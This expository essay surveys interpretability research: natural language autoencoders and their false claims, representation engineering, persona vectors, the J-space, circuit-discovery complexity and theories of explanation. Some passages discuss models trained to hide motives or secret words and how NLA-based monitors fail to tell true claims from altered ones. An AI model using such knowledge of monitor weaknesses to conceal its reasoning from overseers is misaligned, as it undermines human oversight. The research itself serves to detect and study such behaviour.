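Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". At the line break, the NLA's text described a verse about a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned its rhyme before writing any of the second line.

To test this, the researchers edited the text so that "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the difference between them,

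Δ = AR(edited text) − AR(original text),

gave a direction from rabbit to mouse. They then added a scaled-up Δ to the model's own activation at the line break and let it finish the couplet.

When the change was large enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time. Some of the other lines were odd, such as one that compared the hunger to "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the reconstruction of the edited text did not change the rhyme, possibly because the plan matters more at another layer, is spread over several tokens, or was not preserved well enough in the reconstruction.

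Adding a "mouse" direction might make a model more likely to write "mouse" whether or not it had planned anything. Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 hidden instructions that rewarded even numbers, then asked it for an odd number, and it almost always gave an even one. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text and added the resulting difference to the activation. Odd answers became more common than when they added a random vector, although the edit had replaced only words about reward. But the behaviour depended on small details of the set-up, and they could not reproduce it on the public version of the model.

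The text about the rhyme also contained false claims. For example, it quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt.

### How short is the text?

Qwen2.5-7B, an open model that several groups have used to study NLAs, has activations of 3,584 numbers. At 16 bits per number, an activation takes about 57,000 bits. The model's vocabulary has about 152,000 tokens, so identifying one takes about 17 bits. A 150-token text therefore takes about 2,600 bits, or about 1/22 as many as the activation.

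This comparison overstates the text's advantage, because the list of numbers is exact and the text is not. The released NLA for this model has an FVE of 0.752, according to *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, and a crude numerical record could come close to that. If the 3,584 numbers were independent and each followed a bell curve, recording only whether each one was above or below its average would take 3,584 bits and account for about 64 per cent of the variation. Real activations are less varied than that, so a good numerical code could be shorter. The text could be compressed too, because English is predictable. A numerical code of similar accuracy might be just as short as the text, so the text's main advantage is that people can read it.

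A summary of one activation is short, but each layer produces an activation for every token. At 150 tokens per summary, describing one layer's activations for a 1,000-token article would take 150,000 tokens. The NLAs for Claude generate about 500 tokens per activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run them on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

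The two models that write and read the text are also part of the code. For the 27-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 3, *NLA Models* (kitft) lists a verbaliser with 27 billion weights and a reconstructor with 19 billion. At 16 bits a weight, the pair takes up 92 gigabytes, compared with 54 for the network it describes. Rebuilding activations from existing texts requires only the reconstructor, which takes up 38 gigabytes.

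These weights store a lot of knowledge that the text can leave out. The word "rabbit" can change many numbers at once only because the reconstructor has already learned what usually goes with rabbits. A further problem is that the verbaliser is a full language model, so it can identify a topic in the activation and then add plausible details that the activation doesn't contain.

### Starting from false statements

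Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims about the input were common and did not become rarer during training. In the texts for Opus 4.6, about 64 per cent of claims about the input's theme were plausible, compared with 28 per cent of those about particular people or things and 24 per cent of those about details. Claims that recurred in the texts for neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

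Another group of researchers tested how much an NLA depends on the summaries it starts from. They trained several NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, varying only the instructions for writing those summaries. In one version, every summary ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. The verbaliser learned to repeat this sentence, but the main phase of training removed it within the first 100 of about 780 rounds. A sentence that is the same for every activation gives no information about any of them, and it uses up space in a text limited to 150 tokens.

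In the most revealing version, the researchers asked Claude to make every statement in its summaries false. The table compares the resulting NLA with a normal one. To measure what the researchers call plausibility, another Claude model split the texts into claims and judged whether each was true of the input.

| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE before the main phase | 0.61 | 0.33 |
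| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before the main phase | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The false summaries were a handicap at first, but by the end of the main phase of training the two NLAs reconstructed activations about equally well. Yet 99.3 per cent of the claims from the NLA that started with false summaries were implausible. The normal NLA's claims also became less plausible as its reconstructions improved.

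The formula for the error explains why this can happen. Suppose a verbaliser writes "cat" whenever the input is about dogs, and "dog" whenever it is about cats. A reconstructor that swaps the words back gets exactly the same error as one that works with the correct words. More generally, let π be any reversible rule for replacing one text with another. If the verbaliser applies π to everything it writes and the reconstructor first undoes it, then

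AR(π⁻¹(π(z))) = AR(z),

and every reconstruction stays the same. The error therefore can't favour a true text over a false one that carries the same information. Whatever truth the texts have must come from elsewhere, mainly from the starting summaries, the penalty and the knowledge of English that both models inherit.

The researchers offer two hypotheses about how almost entirely false texts could perform so well. One is that a few true parts account for most of the performance. Even when Claude was supposed to write only falsehoods, it usually quoted the last word of the input correctly. The final passage of an NLA's text describes the last token, and removing that passage reduces performance far more than removing the others. An NLA trained on the final passages alone reached an FVE of 0.67.

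The other hypothesis is that false claims can still carry information. One of Claude's summaries wrongly attributed a kind of Latin American textile art to Portuguese fishing villages, but it still showed that the input was about textile art. The reconstructor could also learn subtler patterns in which falsehoods go with which inputs. The two hypotheses are compatible, though the experiment with the final passages directly supports only the first.

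The study used one small, fairly old model and only 20,000 documents. Even its normal NLA produced far fewer plausible claims than the one for Opus 4.6, although different judges may account for part of the gap. The Opus NLA also had a lower FVE, 0.61, so a better reconstruction does not imply a more accurate text. A network can represent its input wrongly, so a claim that is false of the input could in principle be true of the network's state, but this is very unlikely to explain 99.3 per cent of the claims.

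### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a successful reconstruction shows only that a text picks out the right activation. They imagine a text with two parts. The first states that an activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second states that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be all the reconstructor needs, in which case the second could be false or missing without affecting the score.

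A person checking the text for signs of deception would care mostly about the second part. They could test such a claim by changing the activation and watching the output, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Texas and California, but not by measuring the error.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested a released natural language autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. Each comparison gave the reconstructor two descriptions and recorded which one produced a vector closer to the real activation. The activation's own description beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. Another language model then rewrote the descriptions to change one claim, for instance from "trademark" to "copyright". The original description won only 60.2 per cent of these comparisons, with a standard error of 6.7 points, which is barely distinguishable from guessing.

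Changing a claim increased the angle between the reconstruction and the real activation by an average of 0.06 degrees. A light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees, and a description of a different conversation increased it by 23.86 degrees. The reconstructor was much more sensitive to wording than to whether a particular claim was true.

The test covered only 35 conversations and assumed that the NLA's original claims were true. If many of them were false, as in the study of false summaries, then some of the comparisons were between two false claims, with no true claim for the reconstructor to favour. The 60 per cent is therefore a poor measure of how well the reconstructor can detect falsehoods, though it still counts against trusting individual claims.

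Broad themes in the NLA's texts are more reliable, and some have led to discoveries that researchers could confirm in other ways. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the NLA's texts referred to a Russian-speaking user long before the first Russian word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore searched for training examples with translated questions and untranslated answers, and found them.

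In another test, an automated investigator had to work out the hidden motive of a Claude model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the investigator succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 per cent of the time without one, even with other interpretability tools. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to conceal a secret word. The team recovered the word in most cases by verbalising the difference between each model's activations and those of the original model.

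NLAs do much worse at describing the steps of a calculation. Researchers had Gemma 3 answer competition maths problems without writing out any reasoning, and it got 763 wrong. The NLA's text pointed fairly clearly to a particular mistake in only two of these cases. One of these problems was to find the smallest n for which 2ⁿ − 1 and 2ⁿ + 1 both have smaller factors. Gemma answered 561, and the text mentioned Carmichael numbers, of which 561 is the smallest. But another language model suggested the same mistake when given only the problem and the answer, so the NLA's text may also have been a guess.

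Activation oracles, models that answer questions about an activation, have a similar weakness. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* finds that many of their apparent successes come from paraphrasing the text near the activation. Such a paraphrase may be accurate, but anyone with the input could write it.

### One direction at a time

Researchers who already know which property they want to measure can use a much shorter summary. Representation engineering, the approach that Hendrycks and Hiscott favour, looks for a direction in the activations that tracks a property such as honesty. Zou, Phan and colleagues gave the approach its name in *Representation Engineering* (2023). A simple version runs the network on two sets of prompts, one that brings out the property and one that brings out its opposite, and subtracts the average activations:

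v = (average with the property) − (average with the opposite).

The score of a new activation a is v · a / ‖v‖, which measures how far it extends along v. Suppose activations have two numbers, and the averages are (3, 1) for honest answers and (1, 1) for dishonest ones. Then v, the difference between the averages, is (2, 0), and the activation (2.5, 4) has a score of 2.5. This is above 2, the halfway point between the scores of the two averages, so the activation looks more honest than not. The 4 does not affect the score because the second number in v is 0.

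For Qwen2.5-7B, the score replaces 3,584 numbers with one. It predicts whether an answer is likely to be honest, and adding or subtracting v can make the model's answers more or less honest. Like the temperature of a gas, the score leaves out almost everything else, including what a lie is about and why the model told it. The score can also be misleading if the two sets of prompts differ in something besides honesty. For example, if the honest answers in the sample were shorter, v might partly measure length.

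Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to character traits in *Persona Vectors*. They start from a trait's name and a short description, which a language model uses to write instructions that encourage or discourage the trait. The vector is the difference between the network's average activations when it answers under each kind of instruction. They studied evil intent, flattery and a tendency to make up facts.

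The score at the end of a prompt helped predict how strongly the trait would appear in the answer. Much of its predictive power came from differences between kinds of prompt, and predictions were weaker among similar prompts. When further training moved a model's activations along a persona vector, its behaviour usually changed in the same direction. A few persona vectors therefore give a useful summary of how training has changed a model's character, but they leave out unmeasured traits and don't show which steps inside the network lead to the behaviour.

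An NLA can reveal a property that nobody asked about, but it may also describe one that isn't there. Directions don't have this problem, although people can mislabel them. They also take little enough compute to calculate for every token, and researchers can check how often their predictions are right.

### The J-space

The J-space summarises what a model is ready to put into words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for it with a tool called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of slopes, which here record how much each possible output would change if one number in an activation changed slightly. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the lens averages these effects over many contexts. This identifies the concepts that an activation makes the model ready to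 express, even if it never expresses them.

*A global emergent workspace in language models (J-space)* compares the J-space to the "global workspace" of a theory about the human brain, in which a small part of the brain's activity becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning. The paper's experiments suggest that the model can report what is in the J-space, hold a concept there when asked, and use the space for intermediate steps in silent reasoning. The paper reports that once "France" is active there, the model can use it to find the country's capital, currency or continent, so the J-space is more than a list of likely next words.

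The J-space leaves out most of what the network does. When researchers prevented Claude from using it, the model could still hold a conversation but lost more complex abilities. Grammar, fluent writing and the recall of simple facts evidently rely on other parts of the activations. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) locates the J-space in a band of intermediate layers, so the J-space also leaves out the processing in earlier and later layers. Because it consists of concepts that the model could express, it may also miss information that affects the output but that the model cannot report.

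Apolo, a company that has published an account of the work, says the J-space accounts for only a few per cent of the variation in the activations. If so, the fraction of variance explained is a poor measure of what a summary has missed, because an NLA could lose the entire J-space and still score above 0.9.

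## If a short description exists, can it be found, and is it unique?

The summaries in words are short because they leave out most of what the activations contain. A short description that keeps everything important might exist even if no one can find it. A search might also find several that contradict one another.

### No test for the shortest description

No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every object. Suppose one could, and it were 100,000 bits long. A programmer could add a few lines that go through all possible files in order, compute the complexity of each, and print the first file whose complexity is over a million bits. Such a file must exist, because there are infinitely many files and only finitely many programs of up to a million bits. But the whole search program would be little more than 100,000 bits long, and it would print a file that no program of up to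 a million bits can print. This is a contradiction, so the original program can't exist.

A similar argument limits what anyone can prove. A program could go through all the valid proofs in some system of mathematics until it found one showing that a particular file has a complexity above a million bits, then print that file. If the program is much shorter than a million bits, it is itself a shorter description of the file than the proof allows, so a system that never proves falsehoods contains no such proof. A system whose proof checker fits in a megabyte therefore can't prove that a particular 14-gigabyte network needs a description much longer than a megabyte.

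Most files, like most sets of random labels, have no noticeably shorter description. But training does not pick weights at random, so a trained network may be an exception. Attempts to shrink language models a hundredfold without ruining them have failed, which is evidence that copies that small are hard to find but doesn't prove that none exist.

A time limit makes the problem solvable in principle, because someone could run every program of up to a kilobyte for a fixed number of steps and check whether any of them reproduced the network. But there are more than 10^2408 such programs, which is too many to run in practice.

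### Searching for circuits

A mechanistic explanation can be hard to find even when it is easy to check. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied circuit search in networks made only of MLP layers. They call a set of units a sufficient circuit if it still gives the network's answer with all the other units removed. A network with 100 units has about 10^30 possible sets, far too many to try.

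Finding a sufficient circuit below a given size is NP-complete, even for a single known input. Anyone can check a proposed circuit quickly by running it, but no known method finds one quickly in every network, and most computer scientists believe none exists. If the circuit has to work on every possible input, even checking a proposal may take too long.

| What the researcher wants to find | For known inputs | For every input |
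|---|---|---|
| A small set of units that is enough for the answer | Hard | Harder |
| A small set whose removal changes the answer | Hard | Hard |
| A small set that every sufficient circuit draws on | Hard | Hard |
| Units that respond to one group of inputs and not another | Easy | Unknown |
| A sufficient circuit with at least one essential unit | Easy | Unknown |

Restricting the search to shallow networks does not remove the difficulty. Nor does settling for a circuit slightly larger than the smallest, because no fast method can guarantee to come within a fixed number of units of it. (Like the other hardness results, this assumes that some widely believed conjectures about computation are true.)

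The last row of the table describes what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit. It can be found by removing units one at a time until the answer changes. The units that remained just before the change form the circuit, and the unit whose removal caused the change is essential to it. With 1,000 units this takes at most 1,000 runs, but the circuit may contain hundreds of units that contribute nothing.

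In 2023, Conmy and colleagues introduced a widely used automated method that removes components one at a time if the effect on behaviour is small. Adolfi and colleagues think this procedure is why the method produces circuits that are interesting but contain unnecessary parts and can fail on other inputs.

These proofs cover the worst case, which includes networks designed to be as difficult as possible. Trained networks might be easier. Researchers can translate the search for a small circuit on one input into a satisfiability problem, a type of logic puzzle. These problems are also NP-complete, but existing programs solve many of them in practice. Finding the best weights for a network is NP-hard in general too, yet training finds useful ones. Training is a search with an objective that is easy to compute, and the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*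 observes that looking for an explanation becomes such a search if there is a formal way to check explanations.

Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have structure that makes circuits easier to find, but they think the evidence so far is against it. Existing methods often disagree, and many of the circuits they find do not match the network's behaviour. This evidence is ambiguous, because weak methods could fail in the same way on an easy problem. The proofs are also about circuits that reproduce the network's output exactly. It is still unknown whether the search gets easier when a circuit only has to approximate that output, which is all most researchers require. Huang and colleagues, for example, accepted programs that matched the network on 90 per cent of inputs.

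### Does every surprising behaviour have a reason?

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* gives a reason to expect that a trained network's behaviour has an explanation. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that when an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If the digit 3 made up 11 per cent of the digits of π instead of 10, for example, we would expect someone to be able to explain why. A trained language model is surprising in a similar way, because it predicts text far better than a network with random weights.

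The formal version concerns logic circuits, which are arrangements of simple gates that act on bits. A circuit of this kind is reversible if different inputs always give different outputs. ARC considers reversible circuits that turn 3n bits into 3n bits, and asks whether a circuit C has the following property:

P(C): no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros.

With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit shuffled its inputs at random, each of these would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ended in ten zeros, so we would expect about a thousand such outputs. The chance of getting none is about e^(−1,024), or 10^(−445). Some circuits do produce none, but there is a reason when this happens. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

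The computational no-coincidence conjecture states that there is a checking program V that reads a circuit C and a proposed explanation E, runs in polynomial time, and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit C that has property P, there is an explanation E of polynomial length that V accepts.
- For 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, there is no explanation that V accepts.

An earlier version of the conjecture was about circuits that always output 1. ARC dropped it because many random circuits do that anyway, and because a checker could just try a few inputs. With property P and n = 100, a checker that only tried inputs would typically need about 2^100 of them to find a counterexample.

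The explanation doesn't have to be a proof. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the others with no discernible pattern. By a rough calculation, it has a 37 per cent chance of having property P. V has to accept every circuit that has the property, so it will probably have to accept a description of this structure as an explanation, even though most circuits of this kind lack the property. If V were never allowed to accept a circuit that lacks the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most experts believe is false.

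The conjecture allows explanations of polynomial length, which can be longer than the circuits they explain. ARC believes that a length roughly proportional to the circuit's size is probably enough, but for a language model that could still mean gigabytes. ARC also does not require that people can read the explanation, because it wants programs to use it for tasks such as estimating the risk of rare failures. If the conjecture is true and carries over to neural networks, it would support the existence of mechanistic explanations that a computer can check, but they could be long, and there might be no practical way to find them.

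ARC acknowledges that the conjecture could be true for an unsatisfying reason, such as a clever checker that works by sampling and doesn't use the circuit's structure. *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* proves that, given a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. Anyone who accepts the assumption but doubts the stronger versions therefore has a reason to doubt the original. ARC's later work focuses on the matching sampling principle, which *Low probability estimation* presents as a possible definition of mechanistic interpretability tied to practical value.

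Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, take a step towards a version of the conjecture for neural networks. They replace property P with the property that none of a chosen set of inputs makes all of the network's outputs negative. A network with this property is surprising only if the outputs for different inputs are nearly independent in a typical random network. They aren't in very wide ReLU networks. By Dunbar and Aaronson's formula, two inputs that start with a correlation of zero have a correlation of 0.32 after one ReLU layer and 0.49 after two, and it keeps rising towards 1. The correlation shrinks towards zero if the activation function averages zero over a standard normal distribution, which ReLU does once we subtract about 0.4 from its output.

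Dunbar and Aaronson don't take a side on the conjecture. They would count its truth as evidence that rare behaviours leave detectable structure. If it is false, inscrutable circuits could be common, and we should expect to find them inside AI models. But their networks have random weights, and for most activation functions the width has to grow exponentially with the number of layers. Even a proof for these networks would not show whether the same holds for trained ones.

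### Several explanations for one network

A search that succeeds may succeed more than once. Suppose a network receives two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and has to detect when exactly one of them is 1. It has four hidden units:

u₁ = ReLU(a − b), u₂ = ReLU(b − a), u₃ = ReLU(a + b), u₄ = ReLU(a + b − 1).

It answers "yes" if

½(u₁ + u₂) + ½(u₃ − 2u₄)

is above ¼. A researcher who keeps only u₁ and u₂ still gets the right answer for all four possible inputs, and will report that the network checks for "a without b, or b without a". Another researcher keeps only u₃ and u₄, also gets every answer right, and reports that the network checks for "at least one, but not both". Each has found a sufficient circuit from which no unit can be removed, and the two circuits have no units in common.

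Real networks have the same problem. Researchers searched for explanations of tiny trained networks and found many that passed the field's usual tests but were incompatible with one another.

Further experiments can resolve some of these conflicts. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe a similar case in neuroscience. While a mouse waits to make a movement, activity in a planning area in each half of its brain predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced the area in one half, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the wait was over. Either half can therefore hold the plan and restore it in the other. In the four-unit network, removing either pair of units leaves every answer unchanged, but removing both changes some answers, so the two researchers have each described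 one of two pairs that do the same job.

Hu and colleagues warn that when researchers switch off an attention head, other parts of the language model can partly compensate, so the change in output does not measure what the head normally does. They recommend first stating rival explanations of what a component does, then choosing an intervention for which those explanations predict different results.

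Other disagreements may be impossible to resolve at the level where they arise. For example, sparse autoencoders trained with different random seeds divide the same activations into different features. Hu and colleagues suggest looking for what stays the same at a higher level, citing studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model sizes while the components that carried it out changed. The algorithm in an explanation can therefore be nearly unique even if the list of components is far from unique.

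An algorithm that correctly describes one network may be wrong for another with the same outputs. Kumar and colleagues compare two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. The evolved network has tidy internals, while the conventionally trained one has messy internals, which they call a "fractured entangled representation". An account of the evolved network would match the trained network's picture perfectly, but it would be wrong about how that picture changes when someone changes a weight. If large models also have messy internals, their true mechanistic explanations could be much longer than the shortest explanation of the same behaviour.

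### What would make an explanation the right one?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a trained network contains something an explanation can describe correctly. Under their Explanatory View Hypothesis, a network that generalises contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers can extract. They reason that a network can handle unfamiliar inputs only by using regularities in its training data, and that its internal structure reflects those regularities. They call the ideal account of that structure the network's "ur-explanation".

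Under a stricter standard than matching outputs, an explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's activations at each layer on a given kind of input. A ten-line sorting program fails this standard as an explanation of a network that looks up stored answers, because the two take different steps.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require more than a correlation before they accept that an activation represents a property. The activation must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and changing the activation must be able to make the network process an input as if it had the property when it does not. Lindsey and colleagues' swap from Texas to California meets this last condition.

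Matching the activations isn't enough to pick out one explanation. The full list of weights reproduces every activation exactly, so it is perfectly faithful by this standard, but it isn't an explanation. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* also points out that a network can spread one operation over several layers or fit several operations into one layer, so a layer-by-layer comparison may divide the computation in the wrong places.

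That paper proposes dividing the network into parts chosen for what they do. An explanation must describe each part and how the parts are connected, and these descriptions must combine into an account of the whole network. The description of a part must let a reader reconstruct, to within a chosen tolerance, what the part computes, which rules out descriptions that are true of every part, such as "this part is a mathematical function."

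Among the explanations that pass, the paper prefers the one with the smallest total

L(wiring) + L(parts) + L(interpretation),

where L(wiring) is the number of bits needed to describe the connections, L(parts) the number needed to state what each part computes, and L(interpretation) the number needed to relate the parts to ideas the reader already has. This differs from ordinary MDL, which adds the cost of errors to the cost of the model. Researchers know a network's weights exactly, so they can set a limit on the error and then minimise the length.

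The paper's example is a network that identifies animals and their colours. With 100 animals and ten colours, a single part that handled every combination might need a table with 1,000 entries, while separate parts for animals and colours would need 110 entries in total, plus a little wiring. Under the paper's parsimony criterion, such a change is an improvement if it saves more bits in the wiring and parts than it adds to the interpretation. If it saved 5,000 bits but replaced familiar ideas with ones that took an extra 8,000 bits to explain, the old version would be better.

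### Is the shorter explanation better?

Preferring the shorter of two faithful explanations is reasonable, because the longer one must either repeat itself or miss a regularity, but the choice depends on how faithfulness is tested. If researchers treat the lookup-table network as a single part, they would choose the sorting program, which reproduces what that part computes in far fewer bits. If they require the explanation to match each hidden unit, the program is ruled out. In practice, the compositional proposal relaxes this requirement and only limits the error in the overall output, which would make the program acceptable again.

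The shortest explanation may also be unsuitable for a given purpose. The tolerance determines which rare cases an explanation can ignore, and guaranteeing a system's safety requires a smaller tolerance than steering it roughly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore hold that the best explanation depends partly on what its users value.

A brief and accurate description can still be unreadable. The compositional proposal puts this difficulty into the interpretation term, which nobody yet knows how to measure well, and focuses on shortening the other two terms. It proves that shortening them always improves the whole explanation if the code gives shorter descriptions to networks that people find easier to interpret. That condition assumes much of what the method needs to establish. The paper suggests codes that favour networks with few connections, few dimensions or a clear hierarchy, and it acknowledges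 that the approach will fail for a network whose parts have no simpler interpretation.

The reader's existing concepts matter more when the network is small. Someone who knows trigonometry can learn how Nanda and colleagues' network adds numbers from less than a page. Someone who doesn't might also need a 300-page textbook, which takes 7.2 million bits, making the explanation longer than the network's weights, which take only about 3.6 million. Like the choice of description language, the same textbook would make little difference to the length of a description of several gigabytes. Readers may therefore disagree about which of two explanations is shorter when both are about a page long, but they will agree when the difference is gigabytes.

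A short description of a network helps people only if they can understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish concepts that people don't have yet but could acquire from alien concepts, which a network uses but people could never understand. Under their strong principle of explanatory optimism, humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of certain intelligences, given enough time, good explanations and tools such as external memory. Under the weak principle, the same is true of most of the important behaviour. They think mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if at least the weak principle is true, but they don't argue that either principle is true or specify which intelligences the principles cover.

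It is also unclear what would count against them. If researchers tried for years to understand some feature of a network and failed, the feature might be alien, or they might not yet have found the right way to explain it.
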